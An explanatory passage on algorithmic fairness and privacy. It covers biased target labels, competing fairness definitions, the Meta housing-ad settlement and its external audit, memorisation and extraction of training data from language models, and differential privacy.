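| Employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
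| Reoffending, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Removing a group from the training data usually made little difference, which surprised the researchers. In most of these datasets, a rule learned from the advantaged group seems to have served the other group about as well as a rule learned from both. This is compatible with the earlier example of Rules X and Y, in which minimising average error sacrificed a small group, because that example depends on different rules working best for the two groups.

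Label bias did the most harm when the model could infer from the inputs who belonged to the mislabelled group, because it could then learn to predict bad outcomes for that group alone. When the inputs reveal less about group membership, the false labels affect predictions for everyone. On the employment data, true positive rates fell in both groups as the researchers changed more of the recorded outcomes, so the gap between the groups stayed small while the model got worse. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the labels are accurate.

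Adding more people from a disadvantaged group can be counterproductive if their labels are biased. When 20% of favourable outcomes were changed, leaving the group out of training gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny compared with the variation between runs. Ceccon and colleagues warn that this is not a reason to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data from such groups first for testing, and considering several possible targets.

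An important limit of the experiments is that the test data may already have contained errors, even though the researchers added none. The reoffending dataset, for example, relies on official records. Ceccon and colleagues also propose a way to detect label bias without cleaner data, by checking whether a model separates favourable from unfavourable outcomes less well for one group. Their measure rose with the number of false labels on nearly every dataset but barely changed on the reoffending data. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell a biased record from a real difference between groups using the data alone.

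### Modelling the error

When every available record is biased, a designer can try to model the bias. Suppose the true outcome is βx plus random noise, where x is some input, and the recorded outcome is the true one plus αx plus more noise. Regressing the recorded outcome on x estimates β + α instead of β. If the recording errors are unrelated to x, α is zero and the estimate is right on average. Otherwise, more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

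*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) proposes a measurement model, which treats the true outcome as unknown and describes how the recorded outcome arises from it. The main example is predicting diabetes from survey data that record only diagnosed cases. Each person has an unobserved severity, and has diabetes if it is above zero. A person is diagnosed only if their severity exceeds a second, higher threshold, which is higher still for people without health insurance because they see doctors less. The model assumes that nobody without diabetes is diagnosed.

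Ignoring a small random term, the log-odds of having diabetes equal the log-odds of a diagnosis plus t. Suppose that 20% of insured people of a certain age and weight have a diagnosis, that doctors have missed no cases among them, and that 8.4% of similar uninsured people have a diagnosis.

| Assumed threshold t for uninsured people | Implied share with diabetes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
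| 1 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 29% |

The diagnoses fit every row equally well, so collecting more of them would not show whether uninsured people are healthier, equally healthy or sicker. The value of t has to come from another source, such as public health research that estimates how many people have undiagnosed diabetes. Mikhaeil and colleagues used such research, and their predictions were more accurate and more equitable than those from a regression on diagnoses. They present the example as a demonstration of the method, not as a case study.

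A measurement model thus needs prior knowledge of the structure of the process, such as whether false diagnoses occur, and of a reasonable range for the numbers that the data cannot determine. If the range is wide, the designer can run the model across it and see whether the decisions change. In the diabetes example, a clinic that offers a test to anyone with a risk above 5% would make the same decision in every row, but a clinic with a cut-off of 15% could not decide without knowing more about t.

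A simpler remedy is to drop some inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that when the target is biased, adding an input can make predictions of the true outcome worse. For example, if two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again. But that person has probably committed fewer crimes, since each crime there was more likely to lead to an arrest. A model trained on arrests would use the address to raise the person's score when it should lower it. Mikhaeil and colleagues find that a measurement model can do better than dropping the input if enough is known about how arrests come about. They also warn that adjusting predictions by membership of a protected group may break laws against treating people differently on that basis.

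### When the right outcome is unmeasured or disputed

The first step is to name the outcome that matters, which may be impossible to measure. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that health has many dimensions and no single precise measure. Ideally, the hospital in their study would choose the patients who would benefit most from the programme. It assumes that these are the sickest, so even medical need is a substitute. The count of chronic conditions is also biased because it depends on diagnoses, so people who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are. Predicting it instead of cost probably reduces the bias without removing it.

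Targets can be compared without a perfect measure by using several imperfect ones that go wrong for different reasons. Blood pressure and blood sugar readings do not depend on how much an insurer paid for a patient's care, and like the count of chronic conditions, they indicated that Black patients were sicker at the same score. An employer could likewise compare appraisals with sales figures and work samples. Agreement among such measures is good evidence unless they share a source of error, as they would if the same manager wrote the appraisals and assigned the best sales territories.

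If only one measure is available, a designer can still ask how biased it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Fawkes and colleagues offer a general method for doing this with fairness tests. The analyst draws a diagram of how the bias arises, sets a limit on its size, adds any other reliable knowledge, and computes the highest and lowest values that the fairness measure could take. They found that realistic amounts of bias can make this range too wide to be informative. By their count, 69% of the standard fairness datasets they reviewed use a proxy for the outcome, so many published fairness results may be less reliable than they look. A very wide range is still useful, because it shows that the company needs better data before relying on the model.

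Better measurement will not settle a disagreement about the goal itself. A university whose staff disagree about whether financial aid should raise revenue or widen access has to resolve that before choosing a target. Passi and Barocas argue that ethical scrutiny should include the choice of target, because assessing only the finished model leaves that choice unexamined. Training a model on each side's preferred target can at least show how much the choice affects who is selected. If the models select mostly the same people, the dispute matters little in practice. At the hospital, predicting chronic conditions instead of cost raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 14.1% to 26.7%, a difference too large for the choice to be left to whoever prepares the data.

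## Choosing a fairness measure and checking that meeting it helps anyone

A model with a well-chosen target can still treat groups unequally, like Rule X in the earlier example, which was wrong about 5% of one group and 40% of the other. A designer who wants to prevent this has to say which inequalities matter. Researchers have proposed many fairness measures, and each one depends on an assumption about what people deserve.

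### Four definitions

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan application (Ŷ = 1) or refuses it (Ŷ = 0). Y = 1 means the applicant would repay. A is the applicant's group, defined by a sensitive attribute, which is a personal characteristic, such as race or sex, that raises concerns about unequal treatment.

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

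The formula does not include repayment. According to *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022), the moral claim is that the groups are on average equally deserving of the decision, whatever the recorded outcomes.

Equalised odds compares people who have the same outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

The bank must approve the same share of each group's repayers (the true positive rate) and the same share of each group's defaulters (the false positive rate). The reasoning is that people who would behave the same way deserve the same chance. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates only for repayers.

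Equal predictive value starts from the decision instead:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Approved applicants from every group must be equally likely to repay. This requirement assumes that an approval should mean the same thing for everyone, so that nobody has a reason to trust one group's approvals less.

Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, compares people instead of groups. Let f(x) be the probability that the model approves someone with characteristics x, and let d(x, x′) measure how much two people differ in ways that should matter to the decision. Then:

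|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

If d, the measured difference between two applicants, is only 0.05, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. This follows the old principle that like cases deserve like treatment. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing d. For example, someone has to decide whether two years out of work to raise a child make an applicant relevantly different from one who worked throughout, because the formula doesn't specify which differences are relevant.

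### Why the definitions conflict

Two groups each have 100 loan applicants. In group A 50 would repay, and in group B 20 would, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. A model that approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups satisfies equalised odds exactly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would default | 50 | 80 |
| Repayers approved | 40 | 16 |
| Defaulters approved | 10 | 16 |
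| Share of group approved | 50% | 32% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |

The model fails the other two group measures. It approves 50% of one group and 32% of the other, and an approval is right 80% of the time in group A but only half the time in group B. Group B has four times as many defaulters as repayers, so even a modest false positive rate lets through as many defaulters as repayers. In general, if p is the base rate, the predictive value is

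p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With the same two rates in both groups, different values of p give different predictive values, unless the model approves no defaulters at all.

Adjusting the decisions for group B to equalise one measure leaves another unequal. To raise group B's predictive value to 80% while still approving 16 repayers, the bank could approve only four defaulters, giving a false positive rate of 5% against 20% in group A. To approve 50 people in each group, the bank would need 18 more approvals from group B, but only four of the group's repayers are not already approved, so its predictive value would be at most 40%.

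Alexandra Chouldechova proved a general version of this result. If base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot have the same predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores, with exceptions only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Weerts and colleagues note that demographic parity and equalised odds also conflict when base rates differ, unless the decisions are unrelated to the outcome, as they would be if a bank granted loans by lottery.

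These are theorems, so no better algorithm will get round them. But they depend on the base rates, which come from records. If the target variable is biased, the groups' true rates may be equal and the conflict may exist only in the data.

### When a fairness measure becomes a constraint

Weerts and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on why the groups differ and how the decision affects people. Building on work by Hertweck and colleagues, they trace the steps from a person's innate potential to their actual characteristics, the recorded data, the model's decision, and finally the resulting benefit or harm. Inequality can enter at each step, and different measures suit different steps.

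| Where the inequality enters | Example | Measure it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Between potential and actual characteristics | One group had worse schools | Demographic parity, if potential is equal and everyone selected benefits |
| Between actual characteristics and records | Managers underrate women's work | Demographic parity, if the groups are in fact equally good |
| Between records and decisions | The model detects a disease less well in one sex | Equalised odds, if the records are accurate |
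| Between decisions and their effects | A refusal does more harm to people with few other lenders | Neither in general; it depends on the harm |

Designers often turn the fairness measure into a constraint and look for the most accurate model that satisfies it. Weerts and colleagues argue that this assumes an exception to Goodhart's law, because the measure has to stay good after it becomes a target. They think fairness measures are especially unlikely to stay good, because each is a simple statistic that stands for a complicated moral idea. An algorithm can equalise the statistic without producing the distribution of benefits that made the measure attractive.

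In one of their examples, a model decides who gets a preventive treatment with severe side effects. Group A is more prone to the disease because its members have had poor access to nutritious food, which looks like an injustice that demographic parity might correct. Suppose that 30 of 100 people in group A and 10 of 100 in group B will develop the disease, and that the model identifies all of them. Demographic parity with the same 40 treatments means treating 20 people in each group. Ten people in group A, which the constraint was supposed to protect, then miss a treatment they need, and ten in group B suffer side effects from a treatment they don't need.

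Enforcing equalised odds can also do harm by levelling down, which means closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off and helping nobody. Weerts and colleagues examine a method by Moritz Hardt and colleagues that adjusts a trained model by giving each group its own threshold, the score above which the answer is yes. Where thresholds are not enough, the method decides some cases at random. Suppose the model finds 90% of future patients in group A with a false positive rate of 10%, but only 70% in group B with a false positive rate of 30%. Changing group B's threshold trades one kind of error for the other and cannot make the scores more informative. One way to equalise the rates is to ignore the model for a random half of group A and toss a coin instead, which changes group A's rates to 70% and 30%, matching group B's. Out of every 100 future patients in group A, 20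 more then go untreated, and nobody in group B is better off.

Separate thresholds also contain a hidden judgement about costs. If correct decisions cost nothing and the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold is

t = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

A lender who thinks an unpaid loan is four times as bad as a wrongly refused one should approve applicants whose probability of repaying is above 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 for one group means treating the two mistakes as equally bad for that group. There may be a good reason to do this, such as its members finding it harder to get credit elsewhere. But an algorithm that picks thresholds to maximise accuracy under a fairness constraint can arrive at 0.5 without anyone having considered whether there is a good reason.

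Weerts and colleagues also give cases where fairness constraints work. If managers mark every woman down by about the same amount, lowering the threshold for women by that amount corrects the error. If an employer has a fixed number of interviews, passing over someone from the advantaged group opens a place for someone else, which is not true of a missed diagnosis. Their examples are deliberately simple and cover only immediate effects, so they show how a constraint can fail but not how often it does. The best-documented case from a large system in use is probably housing advertising on Facebook.

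### The Meta settlement

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, and Meta, Facebook's owner, uses algorithms to choose who within it sees the advertisement. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that these algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex and skewed who saw housing advertisements. It was the Justice Department's first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. The two sides settled the same month. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

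The system compares two distributions for each housing advertisement. The delivery ratio is the share of the advertisement's impressions (the times Meta displays it) that go to a group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the advertisements of any kind that Meta showed to the chosen audience in the previous 30 days. The agreement uses "variance" for the distance between them, which is not the variance of statistics textbooks:

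variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The sum is over the groups, which are either men and women or four categories of estimated race. If 40% of a housing advertisement's impressions go to men and 60% to women, and the eligible ratios are 50% each, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Moving a tenth of all impressions from women to men would reduce the variance to zero.

Under this baseline, a group that spends less time on Facebook has a lower eligible ratio because it sees fewer advertisements. In an audience of 100 men and 100 women, where the men saw 6,000 advertisements last month and the women saw 4,000, a fully compliant housing advertisement is shown to men 60% of the time.

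Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* that they chose this baseline because the advertiser's audience is independent of the ranking algorithms and Meta's rules already restrict how advertisers may choose it. They describe the measure as a form of equal opportunity if being in the audience counts as being qualified for the advertisement, and as a form of demographic parity if it does not.

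In January 2023 Meta and the government agreed on coverage targets, the share of housing advertisements that must stay within a given variance.

| | Advertisements with 300 or more impressions | Advertisements with 1,000 or more impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
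| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Meta meets these targets by adjusting bids in the auction that decides which advertisement a user sees. Each advertisement's total bid combines the advertiser's bid with a quality score, and VRS multiplies the advertiser's part by a number above or below one. A learned controller chooses whether to raise or lower that part, using a summary of the user's past activity and a recent measurement of the variance. It does not receive the user's sex or race. To measure variance by race, Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and it adds random noise to the counts for privacy.

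Timmaraju and colleagues tested two versions on the live system for two weeks. The version that could only raise bids reduced the share of advertisements that missed the 10% threshold by 54% for sex and 30% for race. The version that could also lower bids reduced it by 76% and 54%. But lowering a bid closes a gap by showing the advertisement to fewer people in the better-served group, and these test results do not include how many people saw the advertisements.

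### Three ways to hit the target

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that Meta could meet the agreed targets without giving more people access to housing advertisements. The definitions allow this in three ways.

Repeated impressions are one limitation, because the formula counts displays rather than people. In one example, 100 men see an advertisement once each and one woman sees it 100 times. If the eligible ratios are equal, the advertisement's variance is zero.

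Another is levelling down. Suppose 400 women and 600 men each see an advertisement once, and the eligible ratios are again 50%. The variance is 10%, which just meets the looser threshold but misses the stricter one. The table shows four ways to reduce it to zero.

| | Impressions, women | Impressions, men | Variance | Women reached | Men reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 600 | 10% | 400 | 600 |
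| Show it to fewer men | 400 | 400 | 0% | 400 | 400 |
| Show it again to the same women | 600 | 600 | 0% | 400 | 600 |
| Show it to 100 more women and 100 fewer men | 500 | 500 | 0% | 500 | 500 |
| Show it to 200 more women | 600 | 600 | 0% | 600 | 600 |

The variance is the same in the last four rows, but in two of them no additional women hear about the housing. Cutting impressions from 400 for women and 600 for men to 400 for each means that 200 fewer men get the information, and no one benefits. Neither the formula nor the coverage targets prevent the total number of impressions from falling.

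The remaining loophole is that Meta may choose which advertisements to leave out when meeting its coverage targets. Coverage counts advertisements, so one with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from about 33,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms, assuming that housing campaigns vary in size in a similar way. The 81% target for race lets Meta leave out 19% of advertisements. A random 19% would account for 19% of impressions, but the largest 19% accounted for 78.9%. For the 61% target, the largest advertisements that Meta could leave out accounted for 90.3% of impressions.

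Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta picks its exceptions this way. They recommend that the reviewer check, which it could do using the impression counts it receives for each advertisement. They also recommend separate coverage targets for small and large campaigns.

### What the audit found

To measure the system's actual effects, Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical advertisements, one with VRS and one without. Meta requires advertisers to declare housing advertisements, so the researchers chose six advertisements for other things (a hair product, golf, insurance, a financial product and two for education) and switched VRS on by declaring one copy in each pair to be about housing. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and were half Black and half White, and half men and half women. Six advertisements, three audiences,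 and separate tests for race and sex made 36 pairs.

VRS met the settlement's requirements. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS, but with it the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was mostly low even without VRS. Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the results of the VRS copies. This makes the copies look closer to the baseline than an independent estimate might.

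The findings on reach and cost do not depend on that estimate. With VRS on, the number of people an advertisement reached fell by 9.82% on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. The researchers also broke down reach by group for the hair product, which they expected to go mainly to Black women without VRS. In four of six pairs, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement when VRS was on. In a fifth pair, reach fell heavily in one group without a corresponding gain in the other. So levelling down happened in practice, at least for this advertisement, and in most pairs the result was worse than that, because the advertisement also reached fewer people in the less-served group.

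The two copies of each advertisement went to different audiences so that they would not bid against each other, but competition from other advertisers may have differed between those audiences. Three repetitions reduce this problem but do not remove it. The campaigns were also tiny, so the audit cannot establish how VRS affects large ones.

The coverage targets bound Meta only for housing, but it had voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit. The audit found that VRS had much less effect in those two categories. The hair advertisement's audience was 60–65% Black without VRS and 43–44% Black when the researchers labelled it as housing. When they labelled it as employment or credit, the audience was 55–60% Black, and the variance stayed above 10%. The difference is large, although the comparison covers one advertisement on three audiences.

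To test whether making the audience more balanced had to reduce reach, Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method. They divided the $20 equally among White men, White women, Black men and Black women, ran a separate $5 campaign for each, and compared the total with a single $20 campaign under VRS. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in every group they examined, and did so more cheaply.

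Budget splitting is an incomplete remedy, because equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions and the number of campaigns multiplies as more attributes are added. Housing advertisers also cannot do it themselves, because Meta does not let them target these advertisements by sex. Meta could do it for them, using the same estimates of race that VRS relies on. The experiment still shows that fairer delivery does not have to reduce reach. On that point, the audit supports Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights attorney who has brought several cases against Meta. He told ProPublica after the settlement that removing algorithmic bias was a question of will and never of feasibility, which is too strong as a general claim given the theorems above.

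### Meta's position and the end of the agreement

Meta published its defence of the system before the audit. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), the company's vice president of civil rights, wrote that VRS brings the actual audience closer to the eligible one while respecting privacy, and that Meta could not wait to act until experts agreed on what fairness means. Austin also reported that an outside reviewer had confirmed that Meta was meeting its targets.

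That confirmation rests on aggregated data that Meta supplied. The reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, used the data to calculate variance and coverage and found no difference from Meta's own figures. According to Imana and colleagues, Guidehouse ran no test advertisements and received no information about costs, so it could not have noticed a fall in reach per dollar. It had issued five reports by the end of 2024, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. Meta can have complied in every period even if the audit is right, because the compliance review and the audit measured different things.

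The Justice Department had announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026, when the four-year agreement was due to end. A month after that date, Meta's *Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26* (2026) still set special audience rules for campaigns about housing, employment and financial products. These rules govern whom advertisers may target, so they are not evidence that Meta still corrects who sees the ads.

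### Unfairness to groups within groups

VRS has one controller for sex and another for race, and the two vote on whether to raise a bid. This design gives no protection against discrimination on a combination of characteristics, as Ebadolahi (2025) notes in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for lawyers and regulators based on the audit. Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu had described the general problem in 2018 and called it fairness gerrymandering.

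Suppose a lender receives 400 applications, 100 from each combination of sex and age group. The table shows how many it approves.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| 40 and over | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| All ages | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The lender approves half of the men, half of the women, half of the younger applicants and half of the older ones. It satisfies demographic parity for sex and for age, yet a woman under 40 is only a quarter as likely to be approved as a man under 40. This gap can arise without anyone planning it, because the two constraints restrict only the totals in the margins of the table. Within those totals, an optimiser can fill the four cells in whatever way scores best.

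As a remedy, Kearns and colleagues propose checking a large collection of overlapping groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 full combinations, or 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups if some attributes can be left open, as in women under 40 of any race. They prove that finding the worst-treated group in a rich collection can be computationally intractable in the worst case, but ordinary learning algorithms did the search well enough in their experiments on real data. The same search can also run during training, so that the model is adjusted to correct each violation found.

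Chance is a harder problem than computing time. If a lender approves half of all applicants regardless of group, a group of ten will still have two or fewer approvals about 5.5% of the time. Among 1,000 such groups, about 55 would look badly treated by chance alone. Kearns and colleagues deal with this by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population and limiting the product. Women under 40 make up a quarter of the applicants in the table, and their approval rate is 30 points below the overall rate, so their weighted gap is 7.5 points. A group with the same gap but only 1% of the applicants would have a weighted gap of 0.3 points and would pass under a limit of one point.

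The weighting avoids false alarms but gives weak protection to small minorities, who are often the people a fairness rule is meant to protect. A designer concerned about a particular small group should therefore test it separately, and collect more data on it if the result is unclear. All these checks need records of the sensitive attributes, which privacy rules may restrict. Budget splitting has an advantage over VRS because it gives each combination of race and sex its own budget.

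### Counting people as well as gaps

Ebadolahi's minimum standards for advertising include counting the people reached, covering large campaigns as well as small ones, and avoiding levelling down. Imana and colleagues also suggest that an intervention should not reduce the total number of impressions. The same approach works for other fairness targets. A designer can record how many distinct people in each group receive the benefit, how many suffer a harmful mistake, and who bears the burden, first without the target and then with it in force. The groups should include combinations of characteristics.

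The bank from the start of this section could respond to its gap of 18 percentage points in approvals in several ways. The last row of the table assumes that it obtains better records on group B, such as rent payments. These would raise the share of the group's repayers it approves from 80% to 95% and cut the share of defaulters it approves from 20% to 10%.

| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap | Repayers approved in B | Defaulters approved in B |
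|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 32 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| Refuse 18 more people in A | 32 | 32 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Approve 18 more people in B | 50 | 50 | 0 | at most 20 | at least 30 |
| Use better records on B | 50 | 27 | 23 | 19 | 8 |

Refusing more people in group A closes the gap but does not help group B. Approving more people in group B gives loans to at most four who can repay them and at least 14 who cannot. If a default harms the borrower as well as the bank, the extra approvals do group B more harm than good.

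With better records, three more people in group B get a loan they can repay, and eight fewer get a loan they would default on. But the gap in approval rates widens from 18 points to 23, and the model no longer satisfies equalised odds, because its error rates are now lower in group B than in group A. A bank required to close the gap in either approvals or error rates would have a reason to discard the better records.

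## Choosing a definition of privacy and training a model to meet it

Rent records helped the bank make better decisions about group B, but they also gave its model more personal information to memorise, which means storing it so that outsiders can detect or recover it. An objective that measures only accuracy doesn't penalise memorisation and often rewards it. To prevent it, a designer needs a definition of privacy precise enough to use in training, and some plausible definitions are easy to satisfy without protecting anyone.

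### Why accurate models store unusual records

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures memorisation by removing one record and training again:

mem(i) = P(model gives record i's label, trained on all the data) − P(model gives record i's label, trained without record i)

If the bank's model predicts a past borrower's outcome correctly 95% of the time with her record in the data and 30% of the time without it, the difference is 0.65. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when this difference is above a fixed level, such as 0.5.

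Feldman's explanation starts from the many small subpopulations in real data. Suppose one past borrower was a beekeeper who earned nothing for half the year and still repaid, which nothing in the other records would have predicted. Storing this outcome improves the model's predictions if other beekeepers apply now and then, but achieves nothing if no similar person ever applies again. The record alone does not show which will happen. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) notes that useful rare examples can be statistically indistinguishable from outliers and mislabelled examples. A training method that aims for the best accuracy therefore has to store both kinds.

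Feldman calculates how much a model's error rises if it does not do so, using an example with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 records, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are then the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the model gets wrong adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error on new cases. A method that guessed these labels among ten equally common classes would get 90% of them wrong, which would raise its error by about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, from an optimum of around 15%.

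The argument applies only where the other records do not help to predict the label. It also concerns labels, so it does not show that a model has to store names or telephone numbers. But it does mean that accuracy and privacy can conflict directly, and when they do, optimising only for accuracy sacrifices privacy.

### Detecting and recovering training data

Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, usually from how well the model predicts that record. This can be harmful by itself. If the training data came from an addiction clinic, knowing that someone's record was in it reveals that the person was a patient.

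Extraction goes further and recovers the content. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test for language models. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 100-token passage from its training text and check whether it produces the other 50.

A match does not prove memorisation, because some text is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with 5,000 newer passages that were not in that data. When the model completed only 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the new ones, the baseline, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With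 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. A more sensitive method, which uses the probability of each passage instead of a single attempt, put memorisation at 2.64% above the baseline.

These figures are within the range that *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives for earlier estimates, 0.1% to 10% of training sequences. However, averages hide very large differences between books. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. Much of this text would rarely appear in an answer. Even with 100,000 attempts at each passage, the model would reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

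Commercial models retain books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. Most of the paper's experiments, however, recovered no more than 10% of a book.

Popular books are a poor guide to what happens to personal details, because many copies of them appear online. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and telephone numbers in the data for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a specialised dataset, and varied how often each one appeared. They then gave the model the words that came before each detail. Gemma-2-2B completed none of 50 details when they had appeared once, 36% when they had appeared five times, and 90% when they had appeared ten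 times. Gemma-3-1B revealed almost none of the details at ten appearances but 61.7% at fifty.

Repetition makes extraction easier, whereas Feldman's argument is about records that appear only once. The two findings are compatible because a single record can change a model's predictions without the model ever reproducing it. Removing duplicates from the data therefore reduces extraction but does not prevent membership inference.

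### Rules that protect nobody

Removing names from a dataset seldom makes it anonymous because, as Kearns and Roth point out, people can use other sources of information to identify the individuals in it. In 1998 Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed a stricter rule, k-anonymity, which requires each person's identifying details, such as age and address, to match those of at least k − 1 others in the table. The following hospital table satisfies the rule with k = 3.

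| Age | Area | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | North | HIV |
| 30–39 | North | HIV |
| 30–39 | North | HIV |
| 40–49 | South | Diabetes |
| 40–49 | South | Diabetes |
| 40–49 | South | Diabetes |

Someone who knows that a patient is 34 and lives in the north cannot tell which of three rows is hers, but all three give the same diagnosis. The table reveals everyone's illness in this way, and a larger k would not help if each larger group still had a single diagnosis. An algorithm could easily produce such a table if its objective were to satisfy k-anonymity while keeping age and area as useful as possible for predicting illness, because groups with a single diagnosis would score best.

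Requiring several diagnoses in each group of a table does not limit what two tables reveal together. Suppose a patient has visited two hospitals. In the first hospital's table, her group has HIV, asthma and flu, and in the second it has HIV, diabetes and an ulcer. Both tables meet the requirement, but if she has the same diagnosis in both, it must be HIV.

Tests of trained models can mislead in a similar way when they report an average. A defence might completely hide 990 people's records and completely expose another ten. An attacker who guesses about the 990 and is always right about the ten would be right 50.5% of the time, which looks almost like pure guessing. In 2024, Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr criticised published evaluations of privacy defences for missing the most vulnerable records.

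Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B with gradient clipping, which limits how much each example can affect the model. A membership test scored 0.528, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the defence appeared to work. But the model revealed 83.3% of the details that appeared 50 times in the training data, compared with 61.7% for a model trained with no defence. Those details were a tenth of the total, so they had little effect on the test's average score.

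A better test focuses on the records most at risk, including rare and repeated ones, and reports results for each kind separately. It should also try to extract training data directly, because across the models trained without full privacy protection, the membership score was hardly better than chance at predicting which planted details Noor and colleagues could recover.

### Differential privacy

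A table can look anonymous and still give people away. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, avoids this problem by restricting the procedure that produces an output instead of the output's appearance. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a training method, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

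P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) are small, any result is almost as likely without a given person's data as with it. Kearns and Roth describe this as a guarantee of plausible deniability.

Randomising survey answers can provide differential privacy. Suppose a lender asks people whether they have ever missed a rent payment. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who has missed a payment answers yes with probability 3/4, and someone who has not does so with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero. No single answer proves whether that person has missed a payment, but the lender can still estimate the overall rate. If 35% answer yes, about 20% have missed a payment, because 0.25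 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.35.

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a particular person is in the data. If δ is zero, seeing the output can multiply the observer's odds by at most e^ε. An observer who starts at even odds can therefore become at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) certain.

| ε | Greatest certainty, starting at 50% | Greatest certainty, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
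| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

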